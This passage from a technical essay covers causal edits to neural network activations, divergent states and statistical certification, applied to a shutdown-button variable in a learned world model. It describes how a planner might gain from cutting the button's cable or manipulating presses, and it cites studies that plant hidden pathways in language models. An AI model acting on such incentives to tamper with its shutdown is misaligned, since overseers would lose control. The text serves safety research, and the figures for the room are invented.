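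Experimenters should also train the same kind of map on hypotheses they know to be false, such as a carry worth 7, and report those scores next to the real one. This takes little more work than repeating the original training, and it measures how much the map can achieve by itself. If the network performs the task unaided, removing the subspace is a good further test. A much larger drop in performance than random removals cause shows that the network depends on something in the subspace. A small drop is inconclusive, because the network may be compensating or using a second copy.

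For a shutdown button, the difference would matter in the situations that swaps between ordinary runs leave out. Suppose a world model records the button's position but predicts shutdown from the operator's worry, which usually gives the same answer. A parasite that reads the button's position and directly changes the shutdown prediction could pass the swaps between ordinary runs. But if a plan included cutting the cable between the button and the machine, the edited model would still predict that pressing the button shuts the system down, so a planner using causal indifference would have no reason to leave the cable intact.

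## Edits that put activations outside their normal range

As in the adder example, a swap can combine parts of two ordinary states into one that no input produces. Suppose the states a network reaches on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius r, centred on zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. An edit that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × r ≈ 1.41r from the centre.

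Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and prove that swaps cannot produce them exactly when the natural states include every combination of the values that their coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and their counterparts in higher dimensions, meet this condition. DAS could make a tilted rectangle meet it by rotating the coordinates, but no rotation would work for a disc.

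### Three common edits

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three kinds of edit to language models:

- *Mean-difference edits* add the difference between the average activations in two conditions, as the engineer did with the button.
- *Sparse autoencoder reconstructions* replace a state with an approximation that a second network builds from a small number of learned features.
- *Boundless DAS* swaps the subspaces that Wu and colleagues had looked for in Alpaca's price task.

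The researchers measured the difference using the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For two sets of equal size, EMD is the smallest average distance you can get by pairing each edited state with a different natural state. If the natural states are 0 and 1 and the edited ones are 0 and 3, the best pairing gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Two sets of natural states also differ a little, so the researchers subtracted that distance.

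All three kinds of edit produced divergent states, including mean-difference edits that reliably changed the model's answers as intended. Vectors added to activations to steer a model can push activations much further outside their normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), vectors that produced 54% of a reference effect in a Qwen model were 77 times as long as the median natural change, and vectors that produced 82% in a Llama model were 26 times as long. Vectors of natural length had almost no effect.

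Other edits change activations only slightly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes edits to Gemma 3 that left the state's direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity above 0.99) and its length within about 10% of the original. Differences of this size also occur between ordinary trials. However, a small change in an unusual direction would pass both checks.

### When divergence is harmless

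Divergence doesn't undermine most conclusions if it has no effect on what later layers compute. In an example from a talk by Grant and colleagues, the next layer computes x − y and 2x − 2y from a state (x, y). Adding (1, 1) to the state changes neither result. The states (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give 2 and 4, so it doesn't matter whether the network ever reaches (4, 2) without the edit.

An unusual combination can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Suppose the coordinate that represents a button is 1.2 when a worried operator presses it, 0.9 when a calm operator does, and negative when the button is up. Copying 1.2 into the network's state for a calm operator creates a combination that never normally occurs. But 1.2 and 0.9 have the same sign, so the network continues exactly as it would after a calm press.

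Whether divergence matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something and claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. An edit that activates an otherwise inactive part of the network may support the first claim, but it is not evidence for the second.

### A hidden unit that gives the right answer

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim under test, for example by activating a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a network whose state has four numbers, h1 to h4. The next layer has three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

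- u1 = 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5
- u2 = h2 − 0.5
- u3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The network outputs "class A" if u1 + u2 + u3 is above 0, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average of the A states minus the average of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B state should change it to class A.

| State | (h1, h2, h3, h4) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
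|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the expected answer. In case 1, the answer comes entirely from u3, which is 0 for every natural state. Like the parasite features Sutter and colleagues found, this edit succeeds without using the network's normal mechanism. In case 2, the edited state is also unnatural, but the next layer's activations are exactly the same as for a natural A state.

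As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network's answer returns to B, and they conclude that divergence caused the original effect. The check seems too strict, because it also reverses the effect in case 2, where the hidden unit played no part. The point halfway between the A states is not a natural state either, and the network classifies it as B.

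### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit can also have a side effect that stays dormant during the test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number c that depends on the context. The network now chooses the class with the highest score, and A wins ties with B:

- A: u1 + u2 + 0.5u3
- B: 0.25
- C: u3 + c − 1

For the edited case 1, u3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The answer is A, as intended, if c is at most 0.75, and C if c is higher. Without the edit, the network answers C only if c is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested the edit only at c = 0.5 would miss that it gives the wrong class at c = 1.

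Ruling out every dormant change would require testing all possible contexts, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. The problem is worse for a planner, because it searches through many plans and may choose one that creates a context nobody tested.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

Pernicious edits don't always go further from natural states than harmless ones. In the four-number network, both edited states are 0.87 from the nearest natural state, although only one uses the hidden unit.

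The same is true of language models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks included choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so only an edit can activate them. Switching them off shows which successful edits depended on them.

Liu and Chen then took pairs of successful edits, one that needed a planted pathway and one that did not, and calculated how often the first was further from natural states. Chance would give a score of 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that worked for the wrong reason, through the planted pathway, tended to be closer to natural states. This may be because the planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while the normal mechanism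 often needs a larger one.

Liu and Chen got better results by examining later layers. Their test forces every later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check because the test is designed to detect this kind of pathway.

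They also planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination of values unusual. On these pathways, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version of the test that compares whole patterns of activity reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that these edits rarely depend on unusual values. The result doesn't rule out dependence on unusual combinations of values, because the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind.

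### Training an edit to stay close

DAS optimizes an edit only for the right output, so it doesn't penalize using hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty for divergence, the counterfactual latent loss, which they adapt from *Model Alignment Search* (2025). For each swap, the causal model specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The researchers collect natural states with exactly those values and average them to get a target state. The penalty is

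½ × (distance from edited state to target)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of the two)

DAS then minimises its usual loss plus ε times this penalty. On Alpaca's price task, small values of ε reduced the EMD without lowering IIA.

In a second experiment, a small network sorted artificial states into ten classes. Each state had two meaningful coordinates and 16 of pure noise. The researchers applied the penalty only to the meaningful directions and trained one edit on the penalty alone.

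| Edit trained on | EMD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| The penalty | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The penalty therefore did not reduce accuracy. It also improved IIA on groups of classes that were left out of training. The improvement was small: across 30 training runs, a rise of 0.01 in EMD was associated with a fall of about 0.3 percentage points in IIA on these classes.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces all divergence, even when it is harmless. The penalty also assumes that the average of several natural states is a good target, but in the four-number network, the average of the two A states is in class B, so the penalty would pull edits towards the wrong answer.

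Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers, and tested this on GPT-2. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. That loss seems worthwhile, because the penalty also cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

### Unusual values and unusual combinations

Each function in a causal model gives an output for every input, so do(B = 1) has a definite answer even in a situation where nobody would press the button. A trained network also computes an output from any activations, but it was not trained to produce the right output from activations that never occurred during training.

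An edit can easily avoid unusual values, such as 5 for a button coordinate that is always 0 or 1. It is harder to avoid unusual combinations of values, because an intervention that presses the button has to leave a calm operator calm, even if a pressed button and a calm operator rarely occur together.

How serious this is depends on how often the combination occurs. In the worried-operator example, calm operators press the button in 4% of situations, so a world model would be trained on some examples of it. If calm operators never pressed the button, Pearl's formula would divide zero by zero, because it divides by the probability of a press given its causes. The logs would then fit a machine that stops for anyone and a machine that stops only for worried operators equally well. The engineer's causal model rules out the second machine by setting S = B, but the network may have learned either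 rule.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if two properties of a text, such as its sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately from that data alone.

### When looking natural means backtracking

Keeping an edit close to natural states can conflict with cutting a variable off from its causes. Suppose a latent state is (worry, button) and only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur naturally. If the operator is calm and the button is up, do(B = 1) should give (0, 1), which is 1 away from both natural states. The nearest point on the line between those states is (0.5, 0.5), where the button is half pressed and the operator is half worried. The only natural state with the button down is (1, 1), so an edit that presses the button and ends in a natural state must also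 make the operator worried.

The counterfactual latent loss can avoid this only if calm presses occur and someone has labelled the operator's mood, so that the target is an average over calm presses. If the labels cover only the button, the target is an average over all presses, in which worry is 0.82. Penalising distance from that target would train the edit to backtrack.

Image-editing methods make similar mistakes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes one that put dark patches on some women's chins when making faces look older, because age and beards are correlated in the photographs of men.

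Some methods weaken the intervention to keep the result realistic. *FlexCausal* (2026) notes that setting a latent variable to a constant often leads to unrealistic images, so it instead shifts the variable along the average difference between two groups. The new value depends on the old one, so the variable's causes still affect it.

Researchers have long disagreed about the same choice when explaining predictions with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. Calculating these values requires estimating the model's output when only some features are known. One approach fills in the missing features independently of the known ones, as a do-intervention would. This can create impossible people, such as the husband who has never married in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). The other approach conditions on the known features, which keeps the combinations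 realistic but can give credit to features that the model ignores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values were better for identifying what loan applicants could change to lower their predicted risk of default, and conditional values were better for finding which genes cause a simulated drug response.

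A planner with a shutdown button needs the interventional answer, but impossible cases pose a problem for it that they don't pose for the loan applicants. The applicants want to know what the bank's model will output, so its output is correct by definition, however strange the input. The planner needs its world model to correctly predict what would happen if someone wedged the button down on a calm day.

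The conflict disappears if the training data contain the missing combinations. If a simulator sometimes presses the button at random, regardless of the operator's mood, then (0, 1) occurs naturally, and an edit can produce it without backtracking or pushing activations outside their normal range. The random presses would also have to come with everything that normally accompanies a press, such as the phone call to a colleague. Otherwise, the edit could still create a combination that the model has never learned to handle.

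## Digit-reading networks that agree until they are edited

When the logs fit two rules equally well, as with the machine that may stop only for worried operators, an experimenter can find out which rule a network has learned only by trying something the logs don't contain. But trying every possible edit is usually impractical. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) works out which edits are needed, and how many, on a task small enough to check the answer against every permitted edit.

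### Shape or ink

Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large and the rest as small. If the pointer is small, it selects the left digit, and if it is large, it selects the right digit. The correct output is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small. In the image 7, 2, 9, the pointer 7 selects the 9, so the output should be 1.

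The networks compute a single bit for each digit, then use the three bits to compute the output. In the intended causal model, each bit records whether its digit is large. But in the ordinary images, large digits are always red and small digits are always green, so four rules for a bit fit equally well:

| The bit is 1 if the digit is | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
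| large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| large and red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary images never contain the combinations in the two middle columns. Each of the three digits has four possible rules, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate causal models.

Khanzadeh and colleagues examined 50 networks, all of which scored at least 97.6% on ordinary images. The five trained only on images where ink matched size scored 100%, and all five had learned to read ink instead of shape.

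Editing the image separates the two properties. If someone recolours the 9 green, a network that reads shape still outputs 1, while one that reads ink outputs 0. The researchers considered interventions that make one or two changes to the size or ink of the digits, which gives 6 + 15 = 21 per image. For the five ink readers, the intended causal model mispredicted the outcome of 52% of these interventions. By a hand count, the model fails on 10 of the 21 if the left and right digits have the same size and on 12 if they differ.

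### Why more images do not help

The first theorem shows that no amount of ordinary data can settle the question. If two candidates fit the data perfectly but disagree on a share d of the interventions, a researcher who has only the data will reach the same conclusion whichever candidate is true. Where the candidates disagree, the researcher's model can match at most one of them, so it must be wrong about at least one candidate on at least d/2 of the interventions.

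In the digit task, the two most different candidates disagree on about 72% of the 21 interventions. Any model a researcher reports will therefore mispredict at least 36% of them for some network that fits the data. The same argument applies to the two causal models of the operator, which give worry a probability of 0.2 and 0.82 under do(B = 1). Any estimate of this probability made from the logs alone will be off by at least 0.31 under at least one of the two models.

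Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained ordinary image classifiers, without the three bits. After 60,000 images with matching ink, these classifiers made no mistakes on new images of the same kind but gave the wrong output for 50% of single edits. The error on edits fell to 15% when one digit in a hundred had the other colour, and to 3% when one in ten did. Even a few examples of the missing combinations help, though a network may need many images to learn from them.

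### Six edits out of 21

The second theorem concerns a procedure for choosing interventions:

1. List every candidate that fits the observations.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which two of the remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. Make that intervention on the real network, and delete every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention.

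If the true model is on the original list, step 3 never deletes it, so it is among the candidates that remain at the end. Because these candidates all agree, each one correctly predicts the network's output for every permitted intervention, including those nobody has tried. The experimenter can check that the candidates agree without knowing which one is true.

In the image 7, 2, 9, recolouring the 9 shows the right-hand bit for large green digits, and replacing the 9 with a small red digit shows it for small red ones. Making the same two edits to the pointer shows what rule it follows, because the output drops to 0 if the pointer now selects the 2. The left digit affects the output only when the pointer selects it, so to test that digit the experimenter has to change it and the pointer together. They recolour the pointer if the network reads ink, or replace it with a small digit if the network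 reads shape.

That makes six interventions. Because each result is either 0 or 1, five results can distinguish at most 32 candidates, so no method can guarantee an answer with fewer than six interventions. In the experiments, the procedure never needed more than six of the 21 interventions. In a larger version of the task with 4,096 candidates, it needed about 12 of 298.

The guarantee held in all 53,496 runs in which one of the 64 candidates matched the network. It covers only the permitted interventions on one starting image. A network might still behave unexpectedly if someone changed three properties at once or started from a digit in unusual handwriting.

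### When no candidate is right

The guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. To show what happens when it is not, Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten of the 50 networks with a bypass. In these networks the pointer's bit correctly recorded the pointer's size, but the output was computed without that bit, from the pointer's ink, which reached it by a separate route. A probe would have supported the intended model, since the bit was right for 99% of digits whose ink did not match their size.

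The procedure still predicts the bypass networks' outputs correctly as long as the experimenter edits only the image, because one of the candidates has a pointer bit that depends on ink. That candidate gives the right outputs but incorrectly describes what the bit records.

The error matters once the experimenter can also overwrite the bits, as in an interchange intervention. Flipping the pointer's bit has no effect on a bypass network, but all 64 candidates predict that it changes which digit the network selects. Because they agree, the procedure never tests this prediction. It may still flip the pointer's bit to study the left digit, and then it wrongly treats the unchanged output as evidence about the left digit. When the experimenter could change up to two properties or bits, the procedure ended with a false guarantee in every run, and nothing in its results revealed the problem.

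Random interventions can expose false guarantees because they also test predictions that all the candidates share. Twenty of them exposed 93% of the false guarantees, but only 69% in a second study where ink varied continuously from green to red.

In most networks, it is hard to know whether the list of candidates is complete. The researchers could list 64 candidates only because they had built the networks with one bit per digit. They note that a network with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment, and such an alignment can be wrong, as happened with the carry digit in Llama. For a shutdown button, every candidate might include the assumption that the predicted shutdown depends on the coordinates the engineer edits, and the procedure would then never check that assumption.

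### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose an edit fails in a share p of cases. The probability that n independent random tests all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of 300 clean tests in a row would be at most 0.99^300, or about 0.049. In general, n clean tests give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean tests for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

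Twenty clean tests still allow a failure rate as high as 14% by the exact formula, so the random checks on the digit networks could easily miss a less frequent error. Clean tests also do little to distinguish between two low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean tests reduce the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% to only 0.77 times their previous value.

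The tests have to be independent. If an experimenter makes 300 swaps from the same ten source runs, a fault that depends on the source run has only ten chances to appear.

### Stopping early

Testers often check their results during testing and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this repeated checking, which gives testers many chances to stop when the results are good by chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a method that accounts for it. The tester first specifies a distribution of inputs and interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The tester then estimates the average score over that distribution, and IIA is one such average.

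After every test, the method gives a new interval for the average. With 95% probability, *all* of these intervals contain the true value, so the tester can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the infinitely many possible stopping points. At 1,000 tests this gives a margin of about ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 for the same type of interval when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

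A more efficient version imagines a gambler for each possible average m. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every result at odds that would be fair if m were the true average. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (score − m)

where the gambler chooses λ, between −½ and ½, using only earlier results. If m is correct, the probability that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The tester therefore rejects every m whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form the interval.

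Suppose every test succeeds, with a score of 1. For m = 0.9, a gambler who always bets the maximum multiplies their money by 1.05 each time and passes $20 after 62 tests. A tester who had fixed the number of tests in advance would need only 29 to rule out a failure rate of 10%, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests needed here.

Asiaee tested the method on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer, chosen because their activations varied most. Each test replaced some of these units' activations, in both the original and the simplified network, with their activations on another image, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in about 99% of tests. The betting method established agreement of at least 90% after 64 tests, while the simplest version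 of the method needed 1,141.

Asiaee also simulated a tester who checked the interval every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

Testers can also run more tests on cases where they suspect the edit fails, as long as they weight the results. Suppose cut cables make up 1% of the specified distribution, but the tester deliberately chooses one for half the tests and draws the other half from that distribution. Cut cables then make up 50.5% of the tests. If the edit fails on all of them and nowhere else, the raw failure rate is 50.5%. Giving each cut-cable test a weight of 0.01/0.505 ≈ 0.02 corrects the estimate to 1%.

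Searching for failures in this way did not generally save time. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that agreement was below 70% in a poor simplification, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To show that agreement was above 90% in a good simplification, random sampling needed 1,217 tests and the sampler that learned from failures needed 3,800.

If an engineer tests 20 candidate sites and reports only the best, the result needs a further correction. A simple one is to divide the 5% significance level by 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% then takes about 600 tests without a failure, instead of 300.

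Asiaee acknowledges that none of this shows that the score measures the right thing. With enough tests, the method would certify a success rate above 90% even for the edit that made a carry worth 7 in Llama, although no correct way of adding carries a 7.

### The distribution behind the number

An upper bound on the failure rate holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. The classifiers trained on matching ink would pass 300 tests on ordinary images, and a bound of 1% would be correct for those images. But the same classifiers fail half the time on single edits.

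The distribution of interventions matters as much as the distribution of inputs. In Asiaee's tests of the 256-unit version, each unit had a 10% chance of taking its value from the other image. When Asiaee raised this to 50%, agreement fell from 99% to about 69%, and none of the simplified networks could be shown to reach 90% agreement.

A rare failure in testing can also become common in use. Suppose one test situation in 1,000 has a cut cable, and an edit to the shutdown button fails in all of these and nowhere else. The probability of 300 clean tests is then 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. The resulting upper limit of 1% on the failure rate is correct, since the true rate in testing is 0.1%. But if half the plans a planner considers involve cutting the cable, the edit will fail in half of all the plans it considers.

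Weighting the test results can sometimes correct for such a difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next case will reveal a *kind* of failure that testing has not found, and extends the method to tests drawn from a different distribution than real use. But weighting requires every case that matters to have some chance of appearing in the tests. Ordinary digit images never include a small red digit, so weighting their results cannot show how a network would respond to one.

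## How to test an edit to a shutdown variable

No published experiment appears to have edited a shutdown variable in a learned world model. Existing shutdown tests measure how agents behave. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, replays recorded runs of agents on ordinary benchmarks and inserts shutdown requests at different points. That can show whether an agent complies, but not whether an edit to its world model acts as do(B = 1). The test described here is therefore a proposal, and its figures for the room and its operator are invented.

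### A room with a faulty button

The room exists only in a simulator. An operator watches a machine that sorts parcels, and a cable connects a stop button to the machine. An agent runs the machine and plans with a world model that learned from camera images. Each episode lasts 20 steps:

- At the start, the simulator draws the operator's mood, which is worried with probability 0.2. Nothing in the images reveals it yet.
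- At step 8, the operator may press the button, with probability 0.9 if worried and 0.05 if calm. A pressed button stays down.
- At step 9, the machine stops if the button is down and the cable is intact.
- Between steps 10 and 20, the operator may phone a colleague, with probability 0.8 if worried and 0.1 if calm.

The machine stops after a delay because, if the button and the machine changed in the same step, an edit that set both would look like an edit that set only the button. Resani and Shi showed a similar problem in a system where effects spread from one object to the next. With one stage of the spread between observations, their model recovered almost perfectly which object affected which, scoring 0.999 out of 1. With four stages, the score fell to 0.337. When observations are that far apart, a chain from A to B to C looks the same as A affecting both B and C.

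To get the right answers, the simulator saves its full state just before step 8 and runs forward from it three times. In one branch a fault pulls the button down, in another a fault jams it in the up position, and in the third nothing interferes. All the branches share the operator's mood and the same random numbers, so any difference between them comes from the fault. Resani and Shi generate the training data for Do-JEPA this way, with a robot's action in place of the fault. An early version of one of their simulators restored the objects' positions but not the contacts between them, and reruns from the same state differed. In the room, the saved state has to include the mood and the random numbers that determine the operator's next moves.

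A coin toss should decide which episodes get a fault. If faults in the room happened mostly when the operator stood near the button, a model could use the operator's position to predict them. The first version of a robot-pushing benchmark by Resani and Shi had a similar problem. They collected the cases where the action moved the block separately from those where it did not, and a classifier could often tell the two apart from information available before the action (it scored 0.834, where 0.5 is chance). After they rebuilt the benchmark, the score fell to 0.50.

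Scores should also include only the cases where a fault in the edit would change the result. The operator presses the button in 22% of episodes without any edit, so an edit that does nothing would get the button's position right 22% of the time for do(B = 1) and 78% of the time for do(B = 0).

### Before the edit

The experimenter first checks the model's predictions without an edit. The model should predict a press in 22% of ordinary episodes, a stop one step after each press, and phone calls in 24% of episodes. The experimenter then shows it the image from the branch where the fault pulled the button down and has it predict the rest of the episode. If the model mispredicts what the machine does here, the experimenter could learn nothing about an edit from its later failure.

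The right answer for worry has to come from the simulator. A model trained only on ordinary episodes will infer worry from the pressed button and predict phone calls in 67% of cases, which is correct for ordinary presses but wrong for a fault. This check therefore cannot supply the right answer for worry, unlike the equivalent check in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*.

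Because of the same inference, subtracting the model's latent state in the jammed branch from its state in the pulled-down branch doesn't isolate the button. The operator is the same in both branches, but the model infers a worry of 0.82 from one image and 0.026 from the other. An edit built from this difference therefore contains 0.79 of worry, exactly like the difference vector that the engineer got from averages.

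A warning light that comes on with either kind of fault can fix this, if the model trains on enough episodes with faults to learn that a press with the light on gives no evidence about the operator. The probability of worry is then 0.20 in both fault branches, and subtracting one branch from the other cancels the effects of both the worry and the light. Without the light, random faults help much less. If a fault pulled the button down in 10% of episodes and left no visible sign, the probability of worry given a pressed button would still be 0.61.

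A probe for worry trained only on ordinary episodes may partly detect the button, because the two nearly always agree. It would then falsely indicate backtracking after a perfect edit. The experimenter should also train the probe on fault episodes, where the button and worry are independent.

If the engineer instead uses Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention training to give the button its own coordinates, the fault branches can supply the labels.

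### The edit and its controls

The experimenter fixes the edit, the limits and the number of tests before looking at any test results. The edit uses only the current latent state and the requested button position, and nothing from the branch it has to match. It acts once, at step 8, because the button latches.

The edit has to act in every rollout, including those where the model already predicts a press. The average worry is then 0.20. If the experimenter edited only the rollouts with the button still up, the correct average would be 0.026, because in those rollouts the operator had the chance to press and did not.

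The controls are the same four as in the two-disc experiment, and all of them should fail: no edit, a random edit of equal size, an edit aimed at a light switch beside the button, and the correct edit applied at the wrong step.

### Twelve steps without help

After the edit, the model runs from step 9 to step 20 on its own predictions. At each step, the experimenter decodes the button, the worry, the machine and the rest of the room from the whole latent state. Decoding only the directions that the edit changed would miss most of its effect, because the change soon leaves those directions, as Chen and Liu found.

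The experimenter then compares these rollouts with the fault branch. The model has no access to the operator's mood or the simulator's random numbers, so it cannot match each branch exactly. For worry and phone calls, the experimenter compares averages over many saved states.

| Requirement | What to measure | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The button takes the set value | Decoded button position, steps 8 to 20 | It is right in at least 99% of rollouts at every step |
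| Its causes are unaffected | Decoded worry and predicted phone calls | Backtracking is below 5% on the measure given in the next part |
| Its effects follow by the usual mechanisms | Predicted stop, with the cable intact and with it cut | The machine still runs at step 8, and at least 99% of rollouts match the fault branch afterwards |
| Everything else stays the same | Cable, warning light, clock on the wall | Errors are at most 1 percentage point above those of the unedited model |

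Each limit applies separately to do(B = 1) and do(B = 0), and to intact and cut cables, because averaging across groups could obscure a rare failure. By the 3/n rule, showing that a group's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure.

Testing the 5% limit on backtracking takes a similar number of pairs. If the change in worry between an edited rollout and its unedited copy has a standard deviation of 0.1, 400 pairs give the average change to within about 0.01, which is precise enough to test the limit because it corresponds to a change of 0.03.

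### When the rollout makes the operator worried

The second requirement is the most likely to fail, even if the edit changes only the button. In ordinary episodes, an image of a pressed button immediately raises the worry in the model's latent state to 0.82. The model therefore never has to continue from a pressed button and a worry of 0.20, so its training doesn't determine what it should predict from there. It is likely to move towards the situation it was trained on, in which presses follow worry.

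A simple measure of backtracking is how far the decoded worry has moved from the right answer towards the answer that conditioning would give:

backtracking = (decoded worry − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20)

Suppose decoded worry is 0.20 just after the edit and 0.60 four steps later. Backtracking is then 0.40/0.62, or about 65%. The model's predicted phone calls give the same figure without relying on a probe for worry:

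| | Worry | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| do(B = 1) | 0.20 | 24% |
| The edited rollout | 0.60 | 52% |
| Conditioning on a press | 0.82 | 67% |

For do(B = 0), the right answer is still 0.20, and conditioning gives 0.026.

An average of 0.60 could mean that every rollout drifts to 0.60, or that about 65% of them backtrack completely and the rest not at all. Errors can also cancel, so the average might stay at 0.20 even if the edit made calm operators more worried and worried ones calmer. The experimenter should also compare each edited rollout with an unedited one that uses the same random numbers, and report the average absolute change.

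*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that world models drift in this way. Berger and colleagues studied the type of recurrent model behind the Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from states where the model's predictions were unusually uncertain. The rollouts tended to return to regions of the latent space that the training data covered well, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. They present the drift itself as a qualitative observation, and they did not study hidden causes such as a mood.

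In the room, such a drift could lead the model to keep the button down but make the operator worried, or to keep the operator calm but let the button come back up. Checking the result against the table of requirements would reveal either change.

The model's own uncertainty would probably not give a warning. Berger and colleagues measured it as the disagreement among five predictors. It started high in the unusual states but soon fell to the normal level, even as the errors kept growing. *Reading the Room* (2026) found a direction in a recurrent world model's state that tracks unreliable predictions somewhat better, but its correlation with the drift was only about 0.39.

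Backtracking matters because it brings back a motive to manipulate the button. In the lottery example, arranging for nobody to press the button after a win gained 1.67 under conditioning and nothing under the do-operator. If the same mixture held there, the arrangement would gain

(0.40 / 0.62) × 1.67 ≈ 1.08

and the planner would choose it whenever it cost less than that. An edit at the 5% limit would still leave a gain of 0.08, so passing the test makes manipulation less profitable but does not make it worthless. The lottery result may also mix in a different proportion from worry, so the room should contain a lottery and the experimenter should measure this gain directly.

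### Removal, range and new situations

A removal test could easily mislead in ordinary episodes. Inferred worry is 0.82 whenever the button is down and 0.026 whenever it is up, so a model that loses its representation of the button's position could still infer the position from worry, and its predictions might not get worse. The experimenter should run the test on the two fault branches, where worry is 0.20 in both. If the model depends on the removed representation, its predictions of whether the machine stops should fall towards chance there.

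The range check tests whether the edit works only because it produces unusual activations. *Reading the Room* uses a suitable method, which replaces a real state's value along the direction of interest with the value from another real state that is otherwise similar. In the room, the replacement value would come from a pulled-down branch of another episode. If the copied value and the fitted edit lead to different predictions, the fitted edit has probably gone outside the normal range. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the combination of values may still be unusual, so the experimenter should also compare the activity of later layers with their activity in real fault branches.

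The last step is to try situations that played no part in building the edit. Kim recommends testing world models on held-out changes to actions and objects and on delayed effects. For the button, that could mean:

- a cable that someone cuts two steps after the press;
- a second operator who is calm while the first is worried;
- a machine that has handed some of its parcels to another machine;
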